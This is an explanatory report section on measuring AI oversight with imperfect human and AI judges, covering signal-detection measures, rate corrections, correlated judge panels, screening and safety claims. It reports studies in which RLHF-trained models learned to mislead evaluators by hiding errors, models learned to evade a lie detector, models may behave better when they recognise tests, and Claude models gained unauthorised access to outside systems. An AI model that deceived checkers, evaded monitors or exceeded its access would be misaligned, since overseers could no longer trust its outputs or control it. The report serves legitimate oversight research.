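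### Scoring the judge on each subclaim

A single verdict per debate reveals little about where a judge goes wrong. One proposal is to treat each subclaim in a debate as a separate trial. The judge marks every subclaim as true or false, with a confidence rating, before choosing a winner. Researchers can then compare the share of true subclaims the judge accepts with the share of false ones to calculate d-prime, a measure of how well the judge tells the two apart.

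The same two shares would show whether a judge is credulous or sceptical. Asking judges to pick a winner hides that difference, because every judge has to accept one side and reject the other. The confidence ratings would also make it possible to calculate meta-d-prime, which measures how well a judge's confidence separates their right ratings from their wrong ones. A judge with a good d-prime and a poor meta-d-prime can tell true subclaims from false ones but doesn't know when to ask for help.

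Someone has to know which subclaims are true, which is feasible for a short story but much less so for a question no expert can settle. Subclaims in the same debate also depend on one another, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten separate debates. A debater can also mislead with true statements. In the consultancies where the judge never saw the key evidence, the judge could have rated every subclaim correctly and still chosen the wrong answer.

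## Can many weak judgements still measure a rate?

A rater who often misjudges single answers might still be able to measure how often an AI goes wrong by judging enough of them. Epidemiologists similarly use unreliable tests to estimate how common a disease is. Whether this works for AI outputs depends on how the share of answers a rater flags relates to the share that are faulty.

Let b be the true share of faulty answers, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The rater flags a proportion H of the faulty answers, which adds b × H to the share flagged. The rater also flags a proportion F of the sound answers, which adds (1 − b) × F. Together these give the formula used earlier:

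Judged rate = F + (H − F) × b

The judged rate is F when no answers are faulty and H when all are. In between, it follows a straight line with slope H − F, which is Youden's J.

If the rater cannot tell faulty answers from sound ones, H equals F and the line is flat. The rater flags the same share whether 1% or 90% of answers are faulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verdicts then provide no information about the true rate. If the judged rate is still correct, either the rater knew the rate from another source, as the random flagger in the first example did, or the match is a coincidence.

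A slightly better rater has nearly the same problem. Suppose the hit rate is 55% and the false-alarm rate is 45%, a d-prime of about 0.25. When 10% of answers are faulty, the judged rate is 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 46%. When 30% are faulty, it is 48%, so tripling the faults raises the judged rate by only two points.

Any imperfect rater whose error rates stay fixed gets the true rate right, on average, at only one value:

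Rate at which the rater is correct = F ÷ (1 − H + F)

This rater would flag exactly the right share of a test set only if 50% of it were faulty. The rater overestimates any lower rate and underestimates any higher one. Even very good raters overestimate the rate when faults are rare. For example, the experienced readers of AI text would call about 5% of articles AI-written if only 1% were.

### Correcting the judged rate

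Someone who knows H and F can work backwards from the judged rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The correction rearranges the formula above:

True rate = (judged rate − F) ÷ (H − F)

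For the weak rater, a judged rate of 46% gives an estimated true rate of (0.46 − 0.45) ÷ 0.10 = 10%, and a judged rate of 48% gives 30%. Both estimates are correct, so weak judgements can in principle measure a rate.

The difficulty is that dividing by H − F also magnifies random error, here tenfold. If n is the number of independent judgements, each of a different answer, then the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is:

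Standard error = √[judged rate × (1 − judged rate) ÷ n] ÷ (H − F)

Suppose that 10% of answers are faulty and a standard error of two percentage points is good enough. That still leaves a 95% range of roughly 6% to 14%. The number of judgements needed is:

n = (0.46 × 0.54) ÷ (0.02 × 0.10)² ≈ 62,000

At a minute each, that is more than 1,000 hours of work. A checker who never made mistakes would need only 225 answers. The table gives the same calculation for several of the groups described earlier, assuming their error rates stay the same.

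| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged if 10% are faulty | Flagged if 30% are faulty | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge of lies | 47% | 39% | 40% | 41% | 94,000 |
| Weak rater in this example | 55% | 45% | 46% | 48% | 62,000 |
| Programmers checking assertions | 49% | 26% | 28% | 33% | 9,700 |
| Teaching experts | 44% | 10% | 13% | 20% | 2,500 |
| Experienced readers of AI text | 93% | 4% | 13% | 31% | 360 |
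| Perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 225 |

The teaching experts catch fewer faults than the weak rater, but they need far fewer judgements because they raise so few false alarms.

### Finding out the error rates

Those numbers are based on knowing H and F exactly. In practice, researchers have to estimate H from known faulty answers and F from known sound ones, and errors in these estimates can matter more than the number of judgements.

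In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African survey tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study comparing a similar test with a laboratory method implied a hit rate of 94.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from one false positive among 32 people without HIV.

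When faults are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate far more than an equal error in the hit rate. Suppose the weak rater's false-alarm rate is 46%, but the researchers believe it is 45%. With 10% of answers faulty, the rater flags 46.9% of them, and the correction gives an estimate of 19%, nearly double the true rate. A one-point error in the hit rate would change the estimate only from 10% to 11%. Experiments with planted errors are often designed to measure how many errors people catch, but a correction for rare faults depends mainly on how often people flag sound answers.

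Poor estimates of F and H can also produce impossible results. The corrected rate is negative if the judged rate is below the assumed F, and exceeds 100% if the judged rate is above the assumed H. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited whether AI systems recommend items that exist in a catalogue. For one set of films, it estimated one of the judge's error rates from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

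Labelling more cases solves the problem but can make the weak rater unnecessary. Even with unlimited judgements from the weak rater, estimating the rate with a standard error of two percentage points would take about 62,000 labelled cases, nine in ten of them sound. Anyone who can label that many could get the same precision by labelling 225 answers taken at random from the AI's output, without using the weak rater.

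The same comparison applies to AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the AI's verdicts as almost free and examines whether it is better to use a fixed number of human labels to correct them or to measure the rate directly. By the paper's formula, when half the answers are wrong, an AI judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers has to be at least 85% accurate for correction to be the better choice. When one in ten is wrong, it has to be about 93% accurate.

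None of the seven AI judges they tested reached the required standard on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task. On Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined, as intended, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

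### Do the error rates carry over to a new model?

Each estimate requires less labelling if researchers can label one set of cases and reuse the error rates many times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often different reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar points. The researchers had an automated judge compare 65,704 pairs of comments, then corrected the result using its error rates on 70 pairs known to be similar and 94 known to be different. They acknowledge that this assumes the judge's error rates are constant across all the pairs.

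The checker's measured error rates can safely be reused if only the true rate of faults changes. Lee and colleagues show that the correction then stays unbiased, because it doesn't use the share of faulty answers in the labelled set. The correction fails if the faults themselves become easier or harder to spot. The careful checker in the first example catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 3.3% of sound answers. If a new model's faults are subtler and the checker catches only 40% of them, then at a true rate of 10% the checker will flag 7% of answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 5.5%, so the model would appear to have improved when its faults had only become harder to spot.

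Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that error rates can differ greatly between models. Two AI judges marked biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, Mistral Large, H − F was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler then estimated how much more accurate Gemma was than Qwen:

| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
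|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Labels from each model, refined with the judge's verdicts | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates to correct both models' results made a wrong estimate worse, and the interval still excluded the true value. Using separate error rates avoided this, but the interval was too wide to be useful. In mathematics, where the judge's error rates did not clearly differ between the two models, the shared correction still gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead although the models were almost exactly tied. Sharing error rates can therefore be unsafe even when a check finds no clear difference between them.

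The last method in the table belongs to a family called prediction-powered inference. Researchers label a random sample of the new model's own answers and calculate the rate directly. They then adjust it according to how the judge's verdicts on the sample compare with its verdicts on the full set:

Estimate = rate in labelled sample + λ × (judged rate in full set − judged rate in labelled sample)

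The weight λ is larger when the judge is better. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate relies on the labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this approach more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. However, the labelled sample must represent the answers under study. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the true rate differs between the two. For a new AI model, it is usually safer to label some of that model's answers, if somebody can label them correctly.

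If a judge almost never raises false alarms, a simpler approach is to use its results to set a minimum rate. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used an AI judge, which labelled 10.91% of responses "state-aligned". Comparison with human labels showed that the judge missed many such responses but wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the others, so the paper reports the rate as "at least 10.91%". That minimum is slightly too high, because with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% the true rate could be as low as 9.6%. The 9.6% minimum holds however many cases the judge misses, so it is useful even when nobody knows how many that is.

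### Pooling several raters

Raters can also combine their judgements of the same answer, which could help them identify individual faults as well as measure the rate. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty. One rater who is right 55% of the time is nearly useless, but a majority vote among 101 such raters would be right about 84% of the time, and among 501 about 99%.

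Majority voting works on both faulty and sound answers only if raters are right more than half the time on each kind, not just overall. The average judge in the lie-detection experiments doesn't meet this condition, catching only 47% of lies. A majority vote of 101 such judges would catch about 27% of lies if their errors were independent, and a larger group would catch fewer.

The votes are still useful, because judges suspect lies more often than truths. If the group flagged every statement that at least 44 of the 101 judges suspected, it would catch about 79% of lies and wrongly flag about 20% of truths. Pooling many poor judgements can therefore separate lies from truths well, but choosing the threshold requires knowing the judges' error rates.

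Independence is harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people's errors are usually correlated even if they never communicate, because they see the same evidence and share ways of thinking. If misleading evidence makes most of them wrong, adding more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, only 10% of the programmers who saw one plausible but incorrect AI-written assertion rejected it, so a large panel of similar programmers would almost certainly have approved it.

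A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlated errors cost. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth only this many independent votes:

Effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine AI models from seven developers. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen most often by 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 independent votes.

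The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of the 1,000 items, but would have been right on about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On two other sets of items, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when they could use the correct answers.

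Two features of the experiment may make panels look worse than they are. Kohli identified the best model using the correct answers, which somebody choosing a judge in advance would not have. People also disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. By the same measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which suggests people's errors are less alike than those of AI models.

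Earlier experiments also found that pooling people's judgements improved accuracy. Combining several viewers' ratings removed most of their errors in spotting deepfakes, and combining votes raised accuracy from 77% to 86% on the reading task in the first sandwiching experiment. Pooling seems to help most when different people notice different things.

Correlated judgements also make rates harder to measure. Suppose researchers collect the weak rater's 62,000 judgements by having 62 people judge each of 1,000 answers. If the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same answer is only 0.1, the standard error is about five points instead of two. Spreading the judgements over as many different answers as possible reduces the standard error. But collecting more judgements does not remove an error that all the raters share, such as extra suspicion after a news story about AI mistakes.

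People and AI systems can share errors too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who treats an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both draw on the same evidence. The person counts the shared evidence twice and becomes too confident. In this model, if the overlap is large enough, seeing the advice makes their decisions worse even though the advice is informative. Agreement between a human checker and an AI judge is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when both have relied on the same source.

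### Telling an AI judge the rate

An AI judge may also get the rate right because the prompt included it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with six small open-weight models, comparing each base model with the version further trained as an assistant. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. For the same texts, some prompts gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as 20% and others as 80%.

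Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, and every shift was towards answering "AI". D-prime changed by an average of only 0.14, in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons the criterion did not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the prompt. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had this problem, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d-prime in only three.

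A shift of 1.19 is large enough to make a judge seem to know the rate. A judge who could not tell which texts were AI-written, and who had no initial leaning, would go from calling about 28% of them AI-written to about 72%. Those figures are fairly close to the stated 20% and 80%, but they come entirely from the prompt. The student raters who heard false rates before watching holiday videos also changed how readily they believed speakers, though by much less.

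The models did not use the stated rate as Bayes' theorem would require, either. The theorem says that a change in the base rate should shift the log-odds of every text by the same amount, where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "AI" divided by the probability of "human". For a change from 20% to 80%, the shift should be:

ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After further training, five of the six shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. One trained model's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the share of human texts before the share of AI texts.

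These models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and many could barely tell the texts apart, so larger models may use a stated rate more sensibly. But larger models can also be badly wrong about the rate. In Laubrock's pilot work, none of four commercial models labelled more than 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts greatly understated how many messages were AI-written, but its confidence ratings still separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt.

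Because the prompt moves the criterion, it changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Error rates measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even if the model and the answers are the same. Researchers who want to correct an AI judge's verdicts need to measure its error rates with the same prompt they will use to collect those verdicts, and to leave out of that prompt any statement of the rate they are trying to measure.

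## Which oversight tasks need case-by-case judgement, and what should a claim report?

A checker who knows how often an AI system goes wrong, but cannot tell which outputs are wrong, can help a company decide whether to adopt the system. The same checker cannot help an employee decide whether to send a letter the system has drafted, because the employee needs to know whether that particular letter is wrong.

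### When a rate or a spot check is enough

Many decisions about AI concern all its outputs together, so oversight often doesn't require finding every bad one. Suppose a firm pays people 50 cents to sort each customer email, and they make almost no mistakes. An AI could do the sorting for almost nothing, but each email it misdirects would cost $5 to fix. An experienced employee checks 500 emails at random and finds that the AI misdirected ten, or 2%. The 95% range for the error rate is roughly 0.8% to 3.2%, so errors would cost an average of 4 to 16 cents per email, well below the 50 cents the firm pays now. The firm can therefore adopt the AI without knowing which emails it will misdirect.

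Spot checks suffice here because the errors do little harm and can be undone, and the employee can tell a misdirected email from a correctly sorted one. The sample also has to resemble the rest of the emails, and the AI must not behave differently when someone is checking. The faults must also be common enough to appear in the sample. If one email in 1,000 leaked a customer's private data, a sample of 500 would have only a 39% chance of including a leak.

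A spot check still requires someone to judge individual emails, but only the few in the sample, so an expert can examine each one slowly. If only weak checkers are available, the judged-rate formula can correct their total, as long as someone knows their hit and false-alarm rates.

Ranking two models can require less. If a checker has the same hit rate H and false-alarm rate F on both models, then:

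Difference in judged rates = (H − F) × difference in true rates

Any checker who does better than chance will therefore rank the models correctly given enough judgements, but the number needed may be very large. Suppose 10% of one model's answers are faulty and 15% of the other's. For the weak rater in the earlier example, with a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, the judged rates differ by only half a percentage point. The rater would need about 80,000 judgements of each model for the difference to reach two standard errors, while a perfect checker would need about 350.

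Extra judgements don't help if the worse model's faults are harder to see. The checker may then flag fewer of that model's answers and make it look like the better one, as in the earlier example of the new model.

### Training on human approval

Developers also use human judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Random mistakes by the raters do limited damage because they average out over many examples. But the model can also learn to cause mistakes. If a is the share of its outputs that are right, then:

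Share approved = (1 − H) + a × (H − F)

The model can increase its approval by being right more often, which raises a, or by making its errors harder to notice, which lowers the hit rate H. With the weak checker above and half the outputs right, raising a by one percentage point raises approval by 0.1 points, while lowering H by one percentage point raises it by 0.5 points. The worse the checker is at telling right outputs from wrong ones, the more approval the model gains from hiding errors compared with avoiding them, but whether it hides or avoids them also depends on which is easier to learn.

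Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained two small open models, one to answer questions about the long stories and articles in QuALITY and the other to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two sources of reward, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY in the debate study by Khan and colleagues, and another that imitated votes on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

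They then had people evaluate outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

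| | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. Anyone who ranked the versions by approval would have chosen the trained ones.

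The evaluators got worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more willing to approve them. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and mistakes by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, as it nearly did, almost all the new mistakes were approvals of wrong programs, and evaluators rejected correct ones about as often as before. Greater willingness to approve would, by itself, have made them reject fewer correct programs, so their discrimination must have fallen. With the first reading reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, and the same calculation implies that they approved more wrong answers and rejected more right ones.

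Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained model's wrong programs could still pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on those tests. On the reading task, the trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved and misled people far less.

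Wen and colleagues warn that developers might miss the problem if they spot-check only a few examples, because the outputs could mislead them too. That is a good objection to quick spot checks, but not to careful ones. The researchers found the problem by comparing a few hundred outputs with answers from readers who had no time limit and with full sets of program tests. A developer with equally reliable answers could do the same, but for many tasks nobody has them.

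The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. There seems to be no direct replication with human evaluators. The closest later work is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This supports the idea that training can raise approval while reducing honesty, but it doesn't show whether checkers' error rates rose.

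### Letting a lie detector choose what people review

One approach is to save the best reviewers for the most suspicious outputs. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a method in which a lie detector reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing a response. Responses that look deceptive go to expensive reviewers who can recognise lies, and the rest go to cheap reviewers who cannot. The detector makes the first case-by-case judgement, so the method depends on its hit and false-alarm rates.

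The model can still earn the most by telling a lie that the detector misses. In these experiments, such a lie earned 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. With one common training method, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Models became honest when the detector caught enough lies, or when training strongly discouraged them from departing from their original behaviour.

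Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tried the method on much larger models. They set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, 34% of the smallest model's responses were still lies that the detector missed, compared with 14% for the largest, which had 405 billion parameters. The improvement with size is encouraging, but 14% is still far more than a developer might expect from the 99% figure, so a detection rate measured before training can be a poor guide to what the detector will miss afterwards.

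The false alarm rate depended on the detector's training data. When each detector was set to catch 90% of lies, one trained on similar data wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest responses from the Qwen family of models. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 43% or 67%. If one response in ten were deceptive, the first detector would send about 11% of all responses to the expensive reviewers, and the worst would send 69%.

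Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers' labels with a fixed rule, so their experiments show what a model may learn from such a system but not how well people would judge the flagged responses. Every lie also contradicted something in the conversation, which makes it easier to catch than a lie nobody can check. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text would have done better than their detector.

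### Screening single outputs

Screening means deciding whether each output can go ahead. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is faulty, and a checker catches 60% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In 100,000 outputs, that gives:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound outputs | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,050 | 89,950 | 100,000 |

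Only 60 of the 10,050 flagged outputs, about 0.6%, are faulty. The checker's d-prime is about 1.5, higher than that of the programmers or teaching experts in the experiments described earlier. Yet if the firm blocked every flagged output, it would lose about 167 sound outputs for each faulty one.

The flags would be more useful if they led to a second review. An expert who reviewed only the flagged outputs would look at a tenth of the total and could find 60% of the faults, whereas a random tenth would contain only 10%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault does and how quickly the expert can clear a false alarm. The 40 faults that the checker passed would still go through.

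Making the checker more cautious about flagging doesn't solve the problem. For half the flags to be real at a 60% hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.06%. If the checker lowered it that far by raising the criterion, with no gain in d-prime, the hit rate would drop to about 4% and only about 7% of the flags would be real.

A second checker with the same error rates could screen the 10,050 flagged outputs. If the two checkers' mistakes were unrelated, the second would confirm 36 of the faults and 999 of the false alarms, so 3.5% of the remaining flags would be real. But the research on panels of judges showed that checkers tend to make the same mistakes, so a second check will usually help less than this.

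### Do people miss more faults when faults are rare?

Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The example instead assumes that the checker catches 60% of faults however rare they are. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that began this work. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

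*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security staff also show the effect, and reports that it has proved hard to reduce.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the effect to a change in criterion rather than poorer discrimination. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one. According to a leading theory, they also give up searching sooner. In the screening example, raising the criterion by 0.5 would cut false alarms from 9,990 to about 3,700, but the checker would catch only 40 of the 100 faults. Overall accuracy would improve, so someone trying to be right as often as possible might reasonably behave this way.

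Knowing the true rate can make a checker worse at screening when missed faults do serious harm. Feedback contributes to this by teaching people how rare the things they are looking for are. Caruso and colleagues describe a study in which people checked whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. They missed more of the mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether they had been right. In experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect also appeared only with feedback.

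Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite: when examples of a category become rarer, they start to include milder cases they would previously have left out. Someone who checks AI outputs and seldom learns whether their verdicts were right might therefore keep flagging as before, or begin to flag trivial faults. Results from lab studies that give feedback may not apply to this kind of work.

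Some evidence comes from people working with AI. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, had people look for a perfect letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around any shape it identified as a T, and in one experiment its accuracy varied from 50% to 95%. People were less likely to notice the AI's errors when it was very accurate. They received no feedback, so they must have judged its reliability from the images themselves or simply trusted it.

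Errors of omission were especially hard to catch. People could check a wrongly boxed shape by looking at it, but they had to search the whole image to find a T the AI had missed. Physicians reviewing AI-written medical notes also had more trouble catching omissions than other errors. Instructions sometimes helped. People caught more missed Ts when the researchers told them that classifying images without a T was especially important.

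*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labeling images for AI systems missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when targets were common. Pooling several people's answers usually reduced both kinds of error, but it did not reduce misses when only 10% of images contained a target. In one of the studies, individuals missed more than half the targets at that rate, so taking a majority vote increased misses.

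Neither study had people check a language model's answers, so the size of the effect for that task is uncertain. But the model errors in the first and the targets in the second were far more common than faults may be in a good AI system. Programmers recognised 49% of incorrect assertions, for example, in a set where about half the assertions were incorrect. They might recognise a much smaller share if they saw only one incorrect assertion a week.

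Researchers have partly countered the effect by mixing in short runs of trials with many targets and giving feedback only on those. An AI company could similarly plant known faults among the outputs that its staff review. This would measure reviewers' hit rate and make them more willing to flag outputs, but it would also produce more false alarms, because it mainly lowers their criterion for flagging.

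### Ruling out rare, serious harm

Ruling out a rare harm is difficult because finding nothing is informative only if the search would have found something. Suppose reviewers search n outputs chosen at random, catch a proportion H of any harmful ones, and find none. If the true rate were b, the chance of this would be about e^(−n × b × H). Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that the search leaves plausible:

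Upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × H)

After a clean search of a million outputs, the upper limit on the rate of bad outputs is 3 in a million if reviewers catch every bad output, 5 in a million if they catch 60%, and 300 in a million if they catch 1%. Nobody can calculate a limit without knowing this hit rate. Someone also has to resolve every flag before calling the search clean, and a false-alarm rate of 10% would produce 100,000 false alarms.

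Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows some of these difficulties. It describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search left out some transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident when it scanned them.

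The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is evidence that the search worked, but four cases are too few to measure its hit rate. A search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than others. A search for signs of internet access also cannot rule out serious misbehaviour that doesn't involve the internet.

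The question becomes harder when an AI might hide its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had discovered. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that the models have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the hit rate in tests will overstate the hit rate in ordinary use.

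METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

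Those judgements are consistent, because someone can have good reasons to believe that a danger is rare without having a method that would reveal it. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mostly on general knowledge of what the models could do, much as a person who knows that most people are honest can believe a stranger without being able to spot a liar. As models become more capable, that knowledge will give less reason to believe the danger is rare, and the quality of the detection methods will matter more.

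A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety when those methods often miss flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the assessment would find the flaw 80% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would find the flaw 20% of the time.

The review was fairly brief, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and was subject to a veto by Anthropic, though the company made no redactions. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, when its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

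Developers can plant harmful behaviour and see whether their methods find it, but planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises by itself. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on wrong programs from the model trained with RLHF. In earlier work, its AUC had been as high as 99.3% on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when it saw a secret trigger.

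### What a claim about oversight should report

Suppose a company tests its checkers on two sets of 10,000 answers. In the first set, 10% of the answers are faulty, and in the second, 1% are. The figures are invented, but the change between the sets resembles the low-prevalence effect:

| | 10% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Sound answers flagged | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) |
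| Share of answers flagged | 15% | 5.4% |
| Flags that are correct | 40% | 8% |
| Checkers' accuracy | 87% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy of approving everything | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy of flagging the true share at random | 82% | 98% |
| d-prime | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A company that reported only accuracy could say that its checkers were right 94.5% of the time when faults were rare, but the separate hit and false-alarm rates show that they missed more than half the faults. These rates also show that the checkers were no worse at telling good answers from bad in the second set, because d-prime stayed the same while the criterion rose. The company could therefore try asking them to flag on weaker evidence before paying for training.

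Two comparisons show how much of the accuracy comes from the mix of good and bad outputs in each set. Approving everything, which is the same as always deferring to the AI, is more accurate than these checkers in both sets. Flagging outputs at random, at the true rate of bad ones, is more accurate than the checkers in the second set. A claim that people make the final decisions more accurate therefore needs evidence that they do better than always deferring to the AI. In an experiment where the AI chooses which answer to defend, their accuracy has to exceed both the AI's own accuracy and the open consultancy baseline.

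The checkers fail to beat deference but can still be useful. In the second set, the 5.4% of answers they flag contain 45% of the faults. If experts review the flagged answers, the final answers can be more accurate than the AI's, even though the checkers' own verdicts are not. The company should therefore say what happens to a flagged answer and report the accuracy of the whole process. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in medical laboratories, recommends similar measures for rare errors, including the share of alerts that are correct, the number of alerts per specimen tested and the work needed to review them.

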